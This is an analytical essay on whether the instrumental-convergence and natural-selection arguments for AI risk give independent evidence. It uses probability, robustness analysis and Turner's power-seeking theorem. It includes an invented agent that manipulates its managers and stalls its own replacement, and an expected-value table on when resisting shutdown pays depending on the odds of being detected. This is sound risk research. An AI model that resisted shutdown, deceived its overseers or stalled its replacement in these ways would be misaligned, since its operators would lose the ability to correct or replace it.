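# Whether instrumental and selection arguments for AI risk give independent evidence

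## The two arguments and the question between them

Researchers who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control often point to self-preservation, which means acting to stay in operation, and power-seeking, which means gathering money, computing capacity, influence and other general means of getting things done. Two arguments support the prediction that future AI systems will have these traits. The *instrumental argument* is that capable agents will seek survival and power because these help achieve almost any goal. The *selection argument* is that AI systems that preserve and spread themselves will become common because people keep and copy them more often.

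The two arguments reach much the same prediction from different starting points, which raises the question of whether they give independent evidence. Suppose a person has already weighed the instrumental argument and decided how worried to be. When she first hears the selection argument, it may give her a second reason for worry, or it may only restate the first in biological terms.

### One case, two explanations

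In an invented example, a wholesaler uses an AI agent to run its purchasing. In January the managers tell the agent to cut the yearly cost of stock by a tenth. In September they decide to replace it with a newer product. The agent sends them a memo that exaggerates the risks of the change, then takes three weeks to hand over supplier records, a job that should take a day.

One explanation is that the agent slows the handover to improve its chances of reaching its target. It has until December to do so, and it will fail if the managers replace it in September. It haggles with suppliers for the same reason, and this explanation doesn't require anyone to have given it a fear of replacement.

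The other explanation is the agent's ancestry. Over several years, software firms have sold dozens of purchasing agents. Customers could remove some of these in an afternoon, and did so whenever they got a cheaper offer, so those products disappeared from the market. Other products became entangled with payments and contracts, or were good at persuading managers to renew. Customers kept those, and rival developers copied them. The wholesaler's agent descends from the products that survived, and it behaves in the way that kept them in place. It need not represent any of this history.

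*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that AI agents have already resisted deactivation in adversarial tests, and attributes this to the pursuit of goals rather than a survival instinct.

Both explanations could be true of the same agent, but they make different predictions when the details change. If the agent had met its target in August and had no further work, the explanation from its task would no longer predict resistance. The explanation from its ancestry still would, because the agent would keep its inherited habit after the work was done. If the agent were instead the first of its kind on the market, it would have no surviving predecessors to inherit the habit from, but an unfinished task would give it as much reason to resist as before.

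An *agent* is a system that chooses its actions to bring about an outcome, and that outcome is its *goal*. An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* as a means to something else. *Training* is the process in which developers adjust a system, usually with large amounts of data and automatic scoring, until it performs as they want or appears to. *Deployment* is the release of the system to do real work. *Fitness* is the rate at which people keep, copy or imitate a kind of AI system, relative to its rivals. Even a bad product has high fitness if customers cannot get rid of it.

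### The instrumental argument

An agent with a goal chooses actions that make achieving it more likely. It can do nothing for the goal after it is shut down, and it can usually do more with more resources. So a capable agent has reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, almost whatever its goal is. If people stand in the way, it also has reason to work around them.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) names Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom as the most prominent advocates of this idea. Omohundro presented it at a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, using the example of a robot that exists only to play chess (transcript in *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009). If its owner turns it off, it plays no more games, so any action that allows this scores very low by the robot's own standard of success. Omohundro predicted that such a robot would try to stop its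 owner from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, unless its designers took great care. The accompanying paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the idea its usual name, *instrumental convergence*. It is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) credits Omohundro with the underlying idea but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Similarly, an AI system may place no value on its own existence and still protect itself, provided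 that its final goal concerns the future and it can do more to achieve that goal by continuing to exist.

Bostrom also keeps evolution out of the reasoning. He writes that an intelligent alien would presumably have evolved, so one might expect it to care about food, injury or offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach or to calculate the digits of pi. He then lists at least three ways to predict what a superintelligent system would do: from the competence of its designers, from the motives of a human brain that it copies, and from the means that almost any goal would require. He does not list selection among rival systems. The instrumental argument is meant to apply even to a single new machine with no ancestors or competitors.

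Researchers still disagree about how strong a conclusion this reasoning supports. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish a strong enough claim to support the fear of human disempowerment.

### The selection argument

The selection argument starts from a population of AI systems. Companies and governments use many different systems, and people keep and copy some and drop others. A system that is hard to remove, or that gains influence over the people who might remove it, will tend to last longer and to serve more often as the model for the next one. After enough rounds, most systems in use will have such traits, whether or not anybody wanted them.

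A version of this idea appeared less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In June 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler, writing as Cellarius, published a letter headed *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. He proposed that usefulness to people has shaped machines as natural selection has shaped plants and animals, and suggested that the watch might one day drive the clock to extinction. He wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" and that machines were gaining powers of self-regulation.

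Butler, however, imagined calm machines without greed or ambition, which would look after people much as people look after horses and dogs, and would rely on people to help them reproduce. People would still lose their supremacy, because they would spend more and more of their lives tending machines they could not do without. His letter therefore only partly anticipates the selection argument. In it, machines multiply because people find them useful, and humans end up subordinate, but the letter does not argue that selection leads to self-preserving behaviour.

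Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, supplied that step in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He asks the reader to compare two AI systems, one that is simple to deactivate and one so bound up with daily operations that deactivating it would be inconvenient or difficult. Operators are much more likely to deactivate the first, which leaves the second to spread. The explanation from ancestry accounts for the wholesaler's agent by extending this comparison to a market over a few years.

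Hendrycks expects "selfishness" to spread, by which he means behavior that increases the spread of a system's own information, often at the expense of others. A system can be selfish in this sense without intending anything. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that takes over an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat both. The fluke does this because earlier flukes that affected ants in this way left more descendants, not because it has a plan.

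In Hendrycks's account, both real usefulness and the mere appearance of it raise an AI system's fitness. He worries that self-preservation and power-seeking raise it too, and that competition will leave people little freedom to select against these traits. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich dispute this last point, arguing that people might breed AI systems for docility, as they have bred many dogs.

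### Whether the two are really distinct

Boudry and Friederich also separate the two arguments more explicitly than most. *The Selfish Machine?* starts from the optimists' argument that humans crave dominance because they evolved, and that since AI systems did not evolve, there is no reason to expect the same craving in them. Boudry and Friederich see two possible replies. The first is instrumental convergence, which would apply even to systems with no evolutionary past. They place it outside the scope of their paper and answer only the "second family of arguments", according to which AI systems do undergo natural selection. Treating the second family separately makes sense only if a reader can accept or reject one family without settling the other. If their objections succeed, they weaken the selection argument but do not affect the instrumental one.

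Hendrycks draws the contrast from the selection side, in an appendix table that compares his "evolutionary" view with an older cluster of beliefs about AI risk. Where the older view has "instrumental convergence", his has "fitness convergence". The new term draws on his earlier discussion of convergent evolution, the process by which eyes and camouflage arose separately in different branches of life. Unrelated kinds of AI system might come to share a trait because it helps each kind spread, just as agents with unrelated goals might come to share a means because it helps each agent succeed. Other rows contrast an AI system that intends to disempower humanity with systems that behave selfishly with or without intent, and a single system in a leading laboratory with many systems out in the world.

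The two kinds of convergence can favour opposite behaviour. Hendrycks observes that a system that hoards power may spread less than one that gives some of it up to create helpers, and that an organism may die to save its relatives. Bostrom notes that software can copy itself and move between machines, so an agent may have little reason to protect one particular copy as long as some system continues to pursue its goal. If the wholesaler replaced its agent with a more skilful one that had the same target, the old agent would have little instrumental reason to object. Its product line would still lose a customer, and a product line that often loses customers this way has low fitness.

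The two arguments rely on different mechanisms. Hendrycks also argues that his account is more robust, because earlier work relied on fragile mechanisms such as flaws in training, whereas AI development will plainly meet the conditions for natural selection. If he is right, readers who found the older accounts unconvincing should take notice of his. But a difference in mechanism does not settle how much new evidence an argument adds. Two engineers might predict that a bridge will collapse, one from the condition of its cables and the other from that of its deck, but both using the same unreliable survey for the weight of traffic. If the survey is wrong, both predictions may be wrong. Defining independent evidence exactly takes some probability theory, but the practical test is to find the assumptions that the two arguments share.

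### Three premises under suspicion

A *shared premise* is one that both arguments depend on, so both fail if it is false. A *private premise* is one that only one of them depends on. Three premises may be shared.

**Competitive deployment** is the release of AI systems for open-ended work by rivals who lose ground if they hold back. It drives Hendrycks's scenario, in which economic or national competition pushes people to hand decisions to machines. Bostrom's version of the instrumental argument does not assume competitive deployment, and he thinks even a superintelligence without competitors would have reason to accumulate resources. But an agent is dangerous only once someone builds it and gives it freedom to act, and rivalry is an obvious explanation of why developers would do that despite the warnings.

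The next candidate is the arrival of capable **long-horizon agents**, AI systems that can pursue an aim through many steps over a long period. Bostrom's argument about self-preservation applies only to agents whose goals lie at least partly in the future. Hendrycks describes companies that begin by giving a system detailed instructions for advertisements and end by telling it to devise whole campaigns and giving it access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

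Both arguments also seem to assume a weak **human veto**, meaning that people have little practical ability to stop, change or withdraw an AI system. Omohundro's chess robot becomes a danger rather than a nuisance when its owner cannot reach the plug. In Hendrycks's scenario, overseers check the work carefully at first, but stop after months or years in which nothing needed correcting. Butler had already seen this difficulty when he called for people to destroy every machine at once. He wrote that if anyone replied that this was impossible, the reply proved that the servitude had begun.

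How far the selection argument should move someone depends on which premise of the instrumental argument she doubted. She may have doubted that argument because she expects people to keep control of the off switch. The same doubt applies to the selection argument, which should move her little unless it also gives her reason to think people will lose that control. If she instead doubted that AI systems will have goals of the kind that Omohundro and Bostrom describe, the selection argument could reasonably change her mind, because it doesn't depend on that premise. Selection shaped the behaviour of the liver fluke, for example, which has no such goals.

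## What makes two arguments independent evidence

In the bridge example, one engineer looked at the cables and the other at the deck. Someone who calls their warnings independent might mean that the second warning adds as much reason for alarm as it would have given alone. She might mean that the bridge can fail in two separate ways, since the cables could snap while the deck holds. Or she might mean that the engineers shared no assumptions, such as the accuracy of the same traffic survey.

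A pair of warnings can have one of these properties without the others. Two engineers who test a bridge's cables with different instruments can give independent evidence about a single way the bridge could fail. A sound new bridge could fail in two ways, since its cables could snap or its deck could give way, but nobody would take that as evidence that it will collapse.

The same ambiguity affects the instrumental and selection arguments. A reader can treat them as evidence for one claim, that future AI systems will preserve themselves and seek power, or treat each as describing a *route*, a causal path that could lead to catastrophe. Combining evidence requires different arithmetic from combining routes, and a premise that both arguments need affects the two calculations differently.

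### Independent evidence

Two pieces of evidence about a claim are *independent* if, for someone who already knows whether the claim is true, learning one does not change how likely the other is. Philosophers of science have worked on this idea for decades, including Elliott Sober in *Independent Evidence About a Common Cause* (1989) and Fitelson in *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* (2001).

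*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon 2017) recounts an example of Fitelson's in which a newspaper and a radio station both report the result of a baseball game. Anyone who reads in the newspaper that the home team won will expect the radio to report the same, so in one sense the reports are connected. But if the reporters worked separately, the reports are connected only because both depend on the game, and someone who saw the game learns nothing from the newspaper about what the radio will report.

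Write H for the claim, E₁ and E₂ for the two pieces of evidence, and P(E₁ | H) for the probability of E₁ if H is true. Independence then requires two equations:

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

P(E₁ and E₂ | not-H) = P(E₁ | not-H) × P(E₂ | not-H)

The common cause principle, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, uses the same two equations. According to this principle, if two events tend to occur together and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that satisfies both equations. In the baseball example, the common cause is the game.

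The second equation is more likely to fail. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* (2015), points out that when a claim is false, something else may still explain all the evidence for it. If the home team lost, the paper and the radio might both report a win because they relied on the same careless news agency. Similarly, if people will keep control of AI systems, both arguments may still look convincing to a reader who wrongly assumes that people will lose control.

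By Fitelson's own definition, two pieces of evidence are independent if each supports the claim just as strongly whether or not one already has the other. As Schupbach explains, any evidence that satisfies both equations also meets this definition.

An argument can be evidence even if it reports no new observation. People learn from arguments because, unlike a perfect reasoner, they don't already know everything that follows from their beliefs. If it is easier to build a convincing case for a true claim than for a false one, finding such a case is some reason to believe the claim. It is a weaker reason if the author chose the conclusion first and then looked for support, since a determined author can find something to say for most conclusions.

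### An example in odds

A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1:9. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is the probability of finding it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. When two pieces of evidence are independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios gives the likelihood ratio of both together.

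Suppose that a reader starts at 10% and that each argument, taken alone, would triple her odds. The instrumental argument moves her from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%. What she should do on hearing the selection argument depends on how it is related to the first:

| Relation of the second argument to the first | Factor it contributes | Final odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 9:9 | 50% |
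| Partly dependent | 1.5 | 4.5:9 | 33% |
| Fully dependent | 1 | 3:9 | 25% |

In the last row, the first argument *screens off* the second. "Screening off", an entry on the forum LessWrong, defines this as when someone who knows the first piece of evidence learns nothing more about the claim from the second.

A second argument adds less evidence if it partly depends on the first. To see how much an independent one adds, take 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true. Suppose each argument looks convincing for 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 3. The first argument then looks convincing for 60 true claims and 180 false ones. If the second is independent, it also looks convincing for 36 of those 60 and 36 of those 180, so half of the claims for which both arguments look convincing are true.

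If the two arguments share a premise that is often mistaken, a mistake that makes the first argument convincing for a false claim will often make the second convincing too. The second argument might then look convincing for 72 of the 180 false claims, and still for 36 of the 60 true ones. Only a third of the claims with two convincing arguments would then be true.

The second argument triples the odds on its own, so the reader could not have found the factor of 1.5 by studying it alone. To find that factor, she has to ask how often the second argument would mislead her in cases where the first already has.

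Partial dependence is common in science. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013), for example, Claveau describes two physics experiments, OPERA and ICARUS, as giving partially independent evidence on whether neutrinos can travel faster than light. On the account he discusses, evidence is more varied when its parts share fewer potential reasons for being unreliable.

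### Arguments with no premise in common

Comparing the premises of two arguments is not enough to settle whether they are independent evidence. Stegenga and Menon show this with an invented murder. Half the suspects come from La Jolla, and the murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond, compared with 40% of the others, and the figures for type A blood are the same. Each clue alone therefore raises the probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%.

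The tests for hair and blood share no important assumption, yet the second clue reverses the effect of the first. This shows that two pieces of evidence can fail to be independent even when they share no premise. Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived and do not suggest that such cases are especially common in science.

Two arguments may also share a premise and still be independent evidence. Stegenga and Menon doubt that any two real lines of evidence rest on wholly separate theories. If two instruments both depend on wave optics, a physicist can treat that theory as certain and ignore it when she asks whether their results are independent. A shared assumption undermines independence when the assumption is itself in doubt.

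In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They had seen it with light and electron microscopes, in cells preserved by several methods. Most scientists later concluded that it was an artefact, and Stegenga and Menon trace the misleading agreement between methods to a shared technique for preparing samples.

In the other episode, by contrast, the conclusion turned out to be basically right despite reasonable criticism of the evidence. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty offered six kinds of evidence that the substance that turns one type of bacterium into another is DNA. The evidence included chemical analysis, the effects of enzymes and the absorption of ultraviolet light. Critics replied that all six kinds depended on a single method of purifying the substance, and that the tests of the day could have missed up to 5%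 protein contamination.

When two arguments share a doubtful premise, their agreement deserves less weight, but that is no reason to believe the opposite conclusion. If the instrumental and selection arguments rest on the same doubtful assumption, that doesn't show that AI systems will be safe.

### Routes that share a premise

A reader who treats the arguments as routes to catastrophe wants to know the probability that at least one of them leads there. Suppose both routes depend on a shared premise, which is true with probability *s*. If the premise is true, the instrumental route leads to catastrophe with probability *a* and the selection route does so independently with probability *b*. If the premise is false, neither route can lead to catastrophe.

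Given the shared premise, both routes fail with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). At least one therefore succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which simplifies to *a* + *b* − *ab*. Since the premise is true with probability *s*, the overall chance of catastrophe is

*s*(*a* + *b* − *ab*).

A forecaster might overlook the overlap. She correctly works out the probability of each route by itself, *sa* and *sb*, and then combines them as though they were independent. Her answer is *sa* + *sb* − *s*²*ab*, which is too high by

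*s*(1 − *s*)*ab*.

She miscalculates the chance that both routes succeed. The shared premise has to come true only once for both, so the chance is *sab*, but she counts the premise twice and gets *s*²*ab*. She therefore underestimates how often the routes succeed together. When they do, the second adds no new catastrophe, so she overestimates the chance of a catastrophe.

| *s* | *a* and *b* | Correct chance | Chance if treated as independent |
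|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 each | 32% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 each | 19.8% | 32.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.4 each | 60.8% | 61.6% |

When the shared premise is nearly certain, as in the last row, the forecaster's estimate is off by less than a percentage point. Her error is largest in the middle row, where the shared premise is unlikely but each route is almost sure to succeed if the premise holds. Her estimate there is nearly two-thirds higher than the correct figure.

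In that row, the shared premise also has a probability *s* of only 20%, so the risk from these routes cannot exceed 20%, however many there are and however convincing each one is. The instrumental route alone gives a risk of 18%. The selection route would also give 18% alone, but adding it to the instrumental route raises the risk by only 1.8 percentage points. In the first row, by contrast, the second route raises the risk from 20% to 32%. Anyone who adjusts a published risk estimate for a second argument therefore needs to know how much of the original doubt was about the shared premise.

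The formula holds *s* fixed, but an argument can also change a reader's estimate of *s*. If the selection argument persuades her that people are more likely to lose control of AI systems than she had thought, it may raise her probability for a premise that the instrumental route also needs. Raising *s* from 0.5 to 0.6 in the first row increases the risk from 32% to 38.4%, with no change to either route.

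The formula also assumes that the routes have nothing in common besides the shared premise. If they tend to succeed or fail together even when that premise is true, the risk is lower than the formula gives. In the first row, it could be as low as 20%, the figure for a single route.

### Routes that exclude each other

Some routes cannot both occur. One version of the instrumental route ends with a single system in permanent control, while one version of the selection route ends with a large population of competing systems that nobody controls. If each outcome would prevent the other, their probabilities add, because no case is counted twice. Two exclusive routes with probabilities of 20% each give a total of 40%, compared with 36% for independent routes and 32% for the routes in the first row of the table.

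A reader who mistakes exclusive routes for independent ones will therefore underestimate the risk. But the probabilities of exclusive routes cannot add up to more than 100%. The routes in the middle row could not be exclusive, because each would succeed 90% of the time if the shared premise were true.

When two routes to catastrophe are mutually exclusive, evidence for one can count against the other. Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe from a single system, a 20% chance of catastrophe from an uncontrolled population, and a 60% chance of no catastrophe. Researchers then find something that is three times as likely if the single-system catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. The probability of the single-system route rises from 20% to 43%, and that of the uncontrolled population falls from 20% to 14%. The finding is evidence against the selection route, but it is not reassuring,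 because the total risk rises from 40% to 57%.

Explanations can compete in a similar way even when both could be true. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), Schupbach says they compete if, once someone accepts one, the other no longer helps to explain the evidence. In the wholesaler's case, a manager who is satisfied that the purchasing agent's unfinished task explains the slow handover no longer has a reason to infer anything about the agent's ancestry from the delay. She should not count the same delay as evidence for both arguments.

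### When models agree

Researchers often trust a result more when they can reach it in several ways. Philosophers call checking for this *robustness analysis*. Its best-known early advocate, the population biologist Richard Levins, wrote in 1966 about the simplified mathematical models that ecologists use. He proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify the rest differently. If the models give similar results, he argued, the result probably does not depend on any one simplification.

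In simple models of predators and prey, for example, a poison that kills both raises the ratio of prey to predators. The early models assumed, unrealistically, that predators never get full and that prey cannot hide. Later modellers dropped these assumptions one after another and still got the same result.

The two AI arguments are more like these models than like laboratory experiments, since each derives a prediction from assumptions. Stegenga and Menon leave models out of their analysis because it is disputed whether agreement between models supports a claim about the world at all.

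Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, objected that models built around a common assumption cannot be independent. Michael Weisberg reports in *Robustness Analysis* (2006) that they also complained that robustness analysis confirms a result without new empirical evidence and works only in unusual circumstances. These objections bear on the AI case because a second argument that AI systems will seek power adds no observation of them doing so, and it may rest on the same doubtful assumption as the first.

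A more modest defence survives these objections. Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni argued in 2010 that agreement between models supports the conditional claim that the result holds, other things being equal, if the core assumptions do. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* explains their reasoning. Any of the false simplifications could have produced the result, and each agreeing model that replaces one of them shows that it was not responsible. The defence requires the simplifications to be independent of one another, but Harris (2021) argues in *The epistemic value of independent lies* that the kind of independence it needs is not achievable.

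For the AI arguments, the core is the premises they share. The instrumental argument also needs systems that pursue goals, and the selection argument needs a population of systems that people keep and copy at different rates. If both lead to power-seeking, the prediction does not depend on either premise alone. In the formula for routes, the second argument can raise the chance of catastrophe given the shared premise from *a* to *a* + *b* − *ab*, but the agreement between the arguments does not support the shared premise.

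Schupbach drops the requirement of independence. His main example begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Brown suspected that the particular kind of pollen was responsible, so he tried others. He also ruled out a vital force in living matter, because grains of minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, moved too. Decades later, the physicist Jean Perrin cited experiments like these as evidence for Einstein's explanation that molecules in the liquid push the grains about.

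These experiments shared most of their features, so a fault in one would often have been a fault in the others. They were far from independent, but each eliminated a rival explanation that earlier experiments had not ruled out. On Schupbach's account, a further result is valuable because it eliminates such a rival, and its value depends on how plausible that rival was. Suppose the favoured explanation has a probability of 30%, and a new result eliminates a rival with a probability of 50% without changing the relative probabilities of the remaining explanations. The favoured explanation rises to 60%. If the rival had a probability of only 5%, the favoured explanation would rise to just under 32%.

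By this standard, the selection argument is most useful as evidence to a reader whose main doubt was whether AI systems will have goals at all, and much less useful to a reader who never doubted this.

Schupbach thinks his account covers models as well as experiments, but Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, doubts this. Molecules in water can explain why grains move in an experiment, but the fact that a medical treatment will work cannot by itself explain why a computer model predicts that it will. The explanation must also include that the model is adequate to the question, and not just by luck. Harris argues that when models make incompatible assumptions, this addition either cannot be true of all of them at once or leaves no rival explanation for a new model to eliminate.

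She illustrates the problem with two rooms of possible witnesses to a murder. In one room, at most one person saw the crime, and the others can only guess or lie. In the other, either everyone saw it or nobody did, and all have agreed to give the same answer. Once a detective has questioned one person in that room, questioning a second is pointless because the answer will be the same.

Agreement between two people can strengthen the evidence even when only one of them witnessed the crime. Suppose there are four equally likely suspects and two people in a room. One is an honest witness and the other guesses at random, but we don't know which is which. If the first person names a suspect, the probability that that suspect is guilty rises from 25% to 62.5%. If the second person names the same suspect, the probability rises to 100%, because one of the two must be the witness.

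A reader who thinks that at most one of the two AI arguments describes the future correctly can still treat their agreement as evidence for the conclusion they share. The agreement is not evidence if both arguments were certain to reach that conclusion whether or not it was true, for example because their proponents would have kept revising them until they did.

### What happens when one argument fails

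One way to find out how two arguments are related is to suppose that one is refuted and ask how that affects the other. The answer depends on which premise is refuted, so a reader should repeat the test for each premise.

In the earlier example, *s* = 0.5 and *a* = *b* = 0.4, so each route alone has a probability of 20% and the overall risk is 32%. If critics show that the shared premise is false, both routes fall to zero. If they instead refute a premise that only the instrumental route depends on, the selection route is unaffected and the overall risk drops from 32% to 20%.

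Suppose a reader learns that the instrumental argument fails, but not why. The failure may be due to the premise it shares with the selection argument, so she should lower her estimate of that premise from 50% to 37.5%. Her estimate for the selection argument then falls to 15%. If she knew exactly why the instrumental argument failed, she might not need to lower her estimate for the selection argument at all.

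Refuting one argument can also strengthen the other. If the two routes are mutually exclusive and each has a probability of 20%, ruling out one raises the other to 25%, because the probabilities of the remaining possibilities must add up to 100%. The total risk still falls, from 40% to 25%.

Competing explanations can show the same pattern. If the wholesaler's managers learn that their agent had met its target before the handover, they still have to explain the delay, and they have more reason than before to suspect the agent's ancestry.

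## The instrumental argument, premise by premise

To find out which premises the two arguments share, one first has to list the premises of each. For a given AI system, the instrumental argument needs six:

1. The system has goals that reach into the future.
2. Survival and power would help it achieve those goals.
3. It can recognise this.
4. Resisting shutdown or acquiring power is worth the cost and the risk.
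5. Nothing else that it values outweighs the gain.
6. Its attempt can succeed on a large scale.

If the first five premises are true, the system will try to preserve itself or gain power. A catastrophe also requires the sixth. The first five could be true of the wholesaler's purchasing agent, and the worst result could be a late handover.

The list starts from a system that already exists and is in use. The researcher Joe Carlsmith's own chain of premises also covers whether anyone will build and use such a system, and he gives each premise a probability.

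### Goals that reach into the future

The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized the case for self-preservation as "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that survival helps a coffee-fetching robot only until it has delivered the coffee. Survival is useful for longer and on a larger scale to a robot with a broader goal, so the paper concentrates on systems with broad goals.

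Some goals give an agent no reason to gather resources. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to improve its own mind or build a fortune, the milk would arrive later.

AI systems may also lack goals in the sense the argument requires. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that stories about instrumental convergence tend to picture an agent with one goal that determines everything it does. A chatbot instead picks its answers partly at random from plausible continuations of a conversation.

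A developer can, however, build a goal-directed system around a language model. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* describes a system in which a user states an objective, the model plans how to reach it, and software carries out the plan and adjusts it as results come in. Such systems can do work that companies would otherwise pay people to do, so developers have a commercial reason to build them. The premise about goals could therefore be true of products built from a language model even if it is false of the model alone.

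### When resisting shutdown pays

Suppose an agent values finishing its work at 100 and leaving it unfinished at 0. There is a 20% chance that its operators will shut it down first, so complying is worth 80. Resisting cuts the chance of shutdown to 2% but lowers the value of either outcome by 5. Resisting is then worth 98 − 5 = 93, so the agent should resist.

Suppose that the operators catch resistance 30% of the time and always respond by shutting the agent down. The agent escapes detection 70% of the time and finishes its work in 98% of those cases, or 68.6% overall. Subtracting 5 for the act of resisting gives resistance a value of 63.6, so the agent should comply. With these numbers, complying is better whenever the chance of detection is above about 13%.

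Other changes to the example matter as much:

| Situation | Value of complying | Value of resisting |
|---|---|---|
| Operators never catch resistance | 80 | 93 |
| Operators catch it 30% of the time | 80 | 63.6 |
| They catch it 30% of the time, and a compliant agent faces a 50% chance of shutdown | 50 | 63.6 |
| They never catch it, but after a shutdown a successor finishes the work 90% of the time | 98 | 94.8 |
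| They never catch it, but the agent counts deceiving them as a loss of 20 | 80 | 73 |

In the third row, the agent expects to be shut down anyway, so it has less to lose by resisting. A risk of detection that would deter an agent that expected to keep running may not deter this one. In the fourth row, the agent has little reason to protect itself because a successor will probably do the work. In the last row, a moderate dislike of deception is enough to cancel the benefit of resisting.

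The agent must also be able to recognise all this. If it does not know that a shutdown is possible, or that it could do anything about one, it has no instrumental motive to resist. It might still resist out of habit, but the instrumental argument would not explain that resistance.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often conflate as instrumental convergence. The weakest, Goal Realization, is that some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they are likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

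Bostrom's definition moves straight from the claim that power is useful to the claim that agents will pursue it. Gallow objects that he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, even though being one might help him achieve his aims, because he values his time more and would probably fail. Thorstad similarly says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

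Defenders sometimes reply that a superintelligent system could acquire power with few downsides. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says there will be few is assuming something about what the agent wants. He is right about some downsides more than others. In the shutdown example, greater skill could lower the chance of detection, but it would not by itself change how much the agent minds deceiving its operators.

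It is an even bigger step from pursuing power to pursuing it catastrophically. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation states, which seek power but do not necessarily destroy all their competitors, since they may also give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Thorstad points out that although most people want some money, very few want to rule the world, partly because the prospect is unappealing.

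Even the weakest claim depends on what its terms mean. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, for example by making its achievement more probable. Gallow raises a similar problem about "power". If it means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, then power is useful to everyone by definition. Free birthday candles are useful in that sense too, but nobody predicts that AI systems will accumulate them.

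### A theorem about keeping options open

Informal arguments leave it unclear how many goals favour power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies this question mathematically, using an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A *reward function* assigns a number to every state, and an *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards usually counting for less.

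In a simplified version of their example, a robot is in a corridor with two doors. If it goes through the left door, it switches off for good. The right door leads to a room with two spots, A and B. The robot can stay at either spot indefinitely, but it cannot return to the corridor. If the robot is very patient, only the reward where it ends up matters.

There are six ways to assign any three different rewards, say 1, 2 and 3, to being off, staying at A and staying at B. Being off gets the highest reward in two of them. In the other four, A or B gets it, so the right-hand door is best, although nobody gave the robot a goal of surviving.

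Turner and colleagues prove this for a large class of environments. Suppose the options that one action leaves open include a copy of the options that another leaves open, meaning that relabelling the states would turn the second set into part of the first. Then, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the first action as favour the second. This holds however patient the agent is. Many models represent shutdown as a state with no way out, so most reward functions in those models favour avoiding it.

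The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by how well an agent can do from a given position, averaged over possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the robot's average reward is 1/2 when it is off and 2/3 when it is in the room, where it can choose the better of two spots.

The theorem concerns optimal policies, which by definition include any step that increases total reward. It therefore assumes that the agent can find the benefits of staying on, which the instrumental argument requires as a separate premise. A trained system may miss these benefits. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

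Turner and colleagues make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. They conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but the theorem does not establish this.

### What the count leaves out

Thorstad argues that the theorem does not support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because an agent that keeps its options open might use them to benefit humanity or save the whales. He thinks the theorem is most naturally used to show that an agent already determined to disempower people would resist shutdown. This leaves open whether any agent would be determined to do so.

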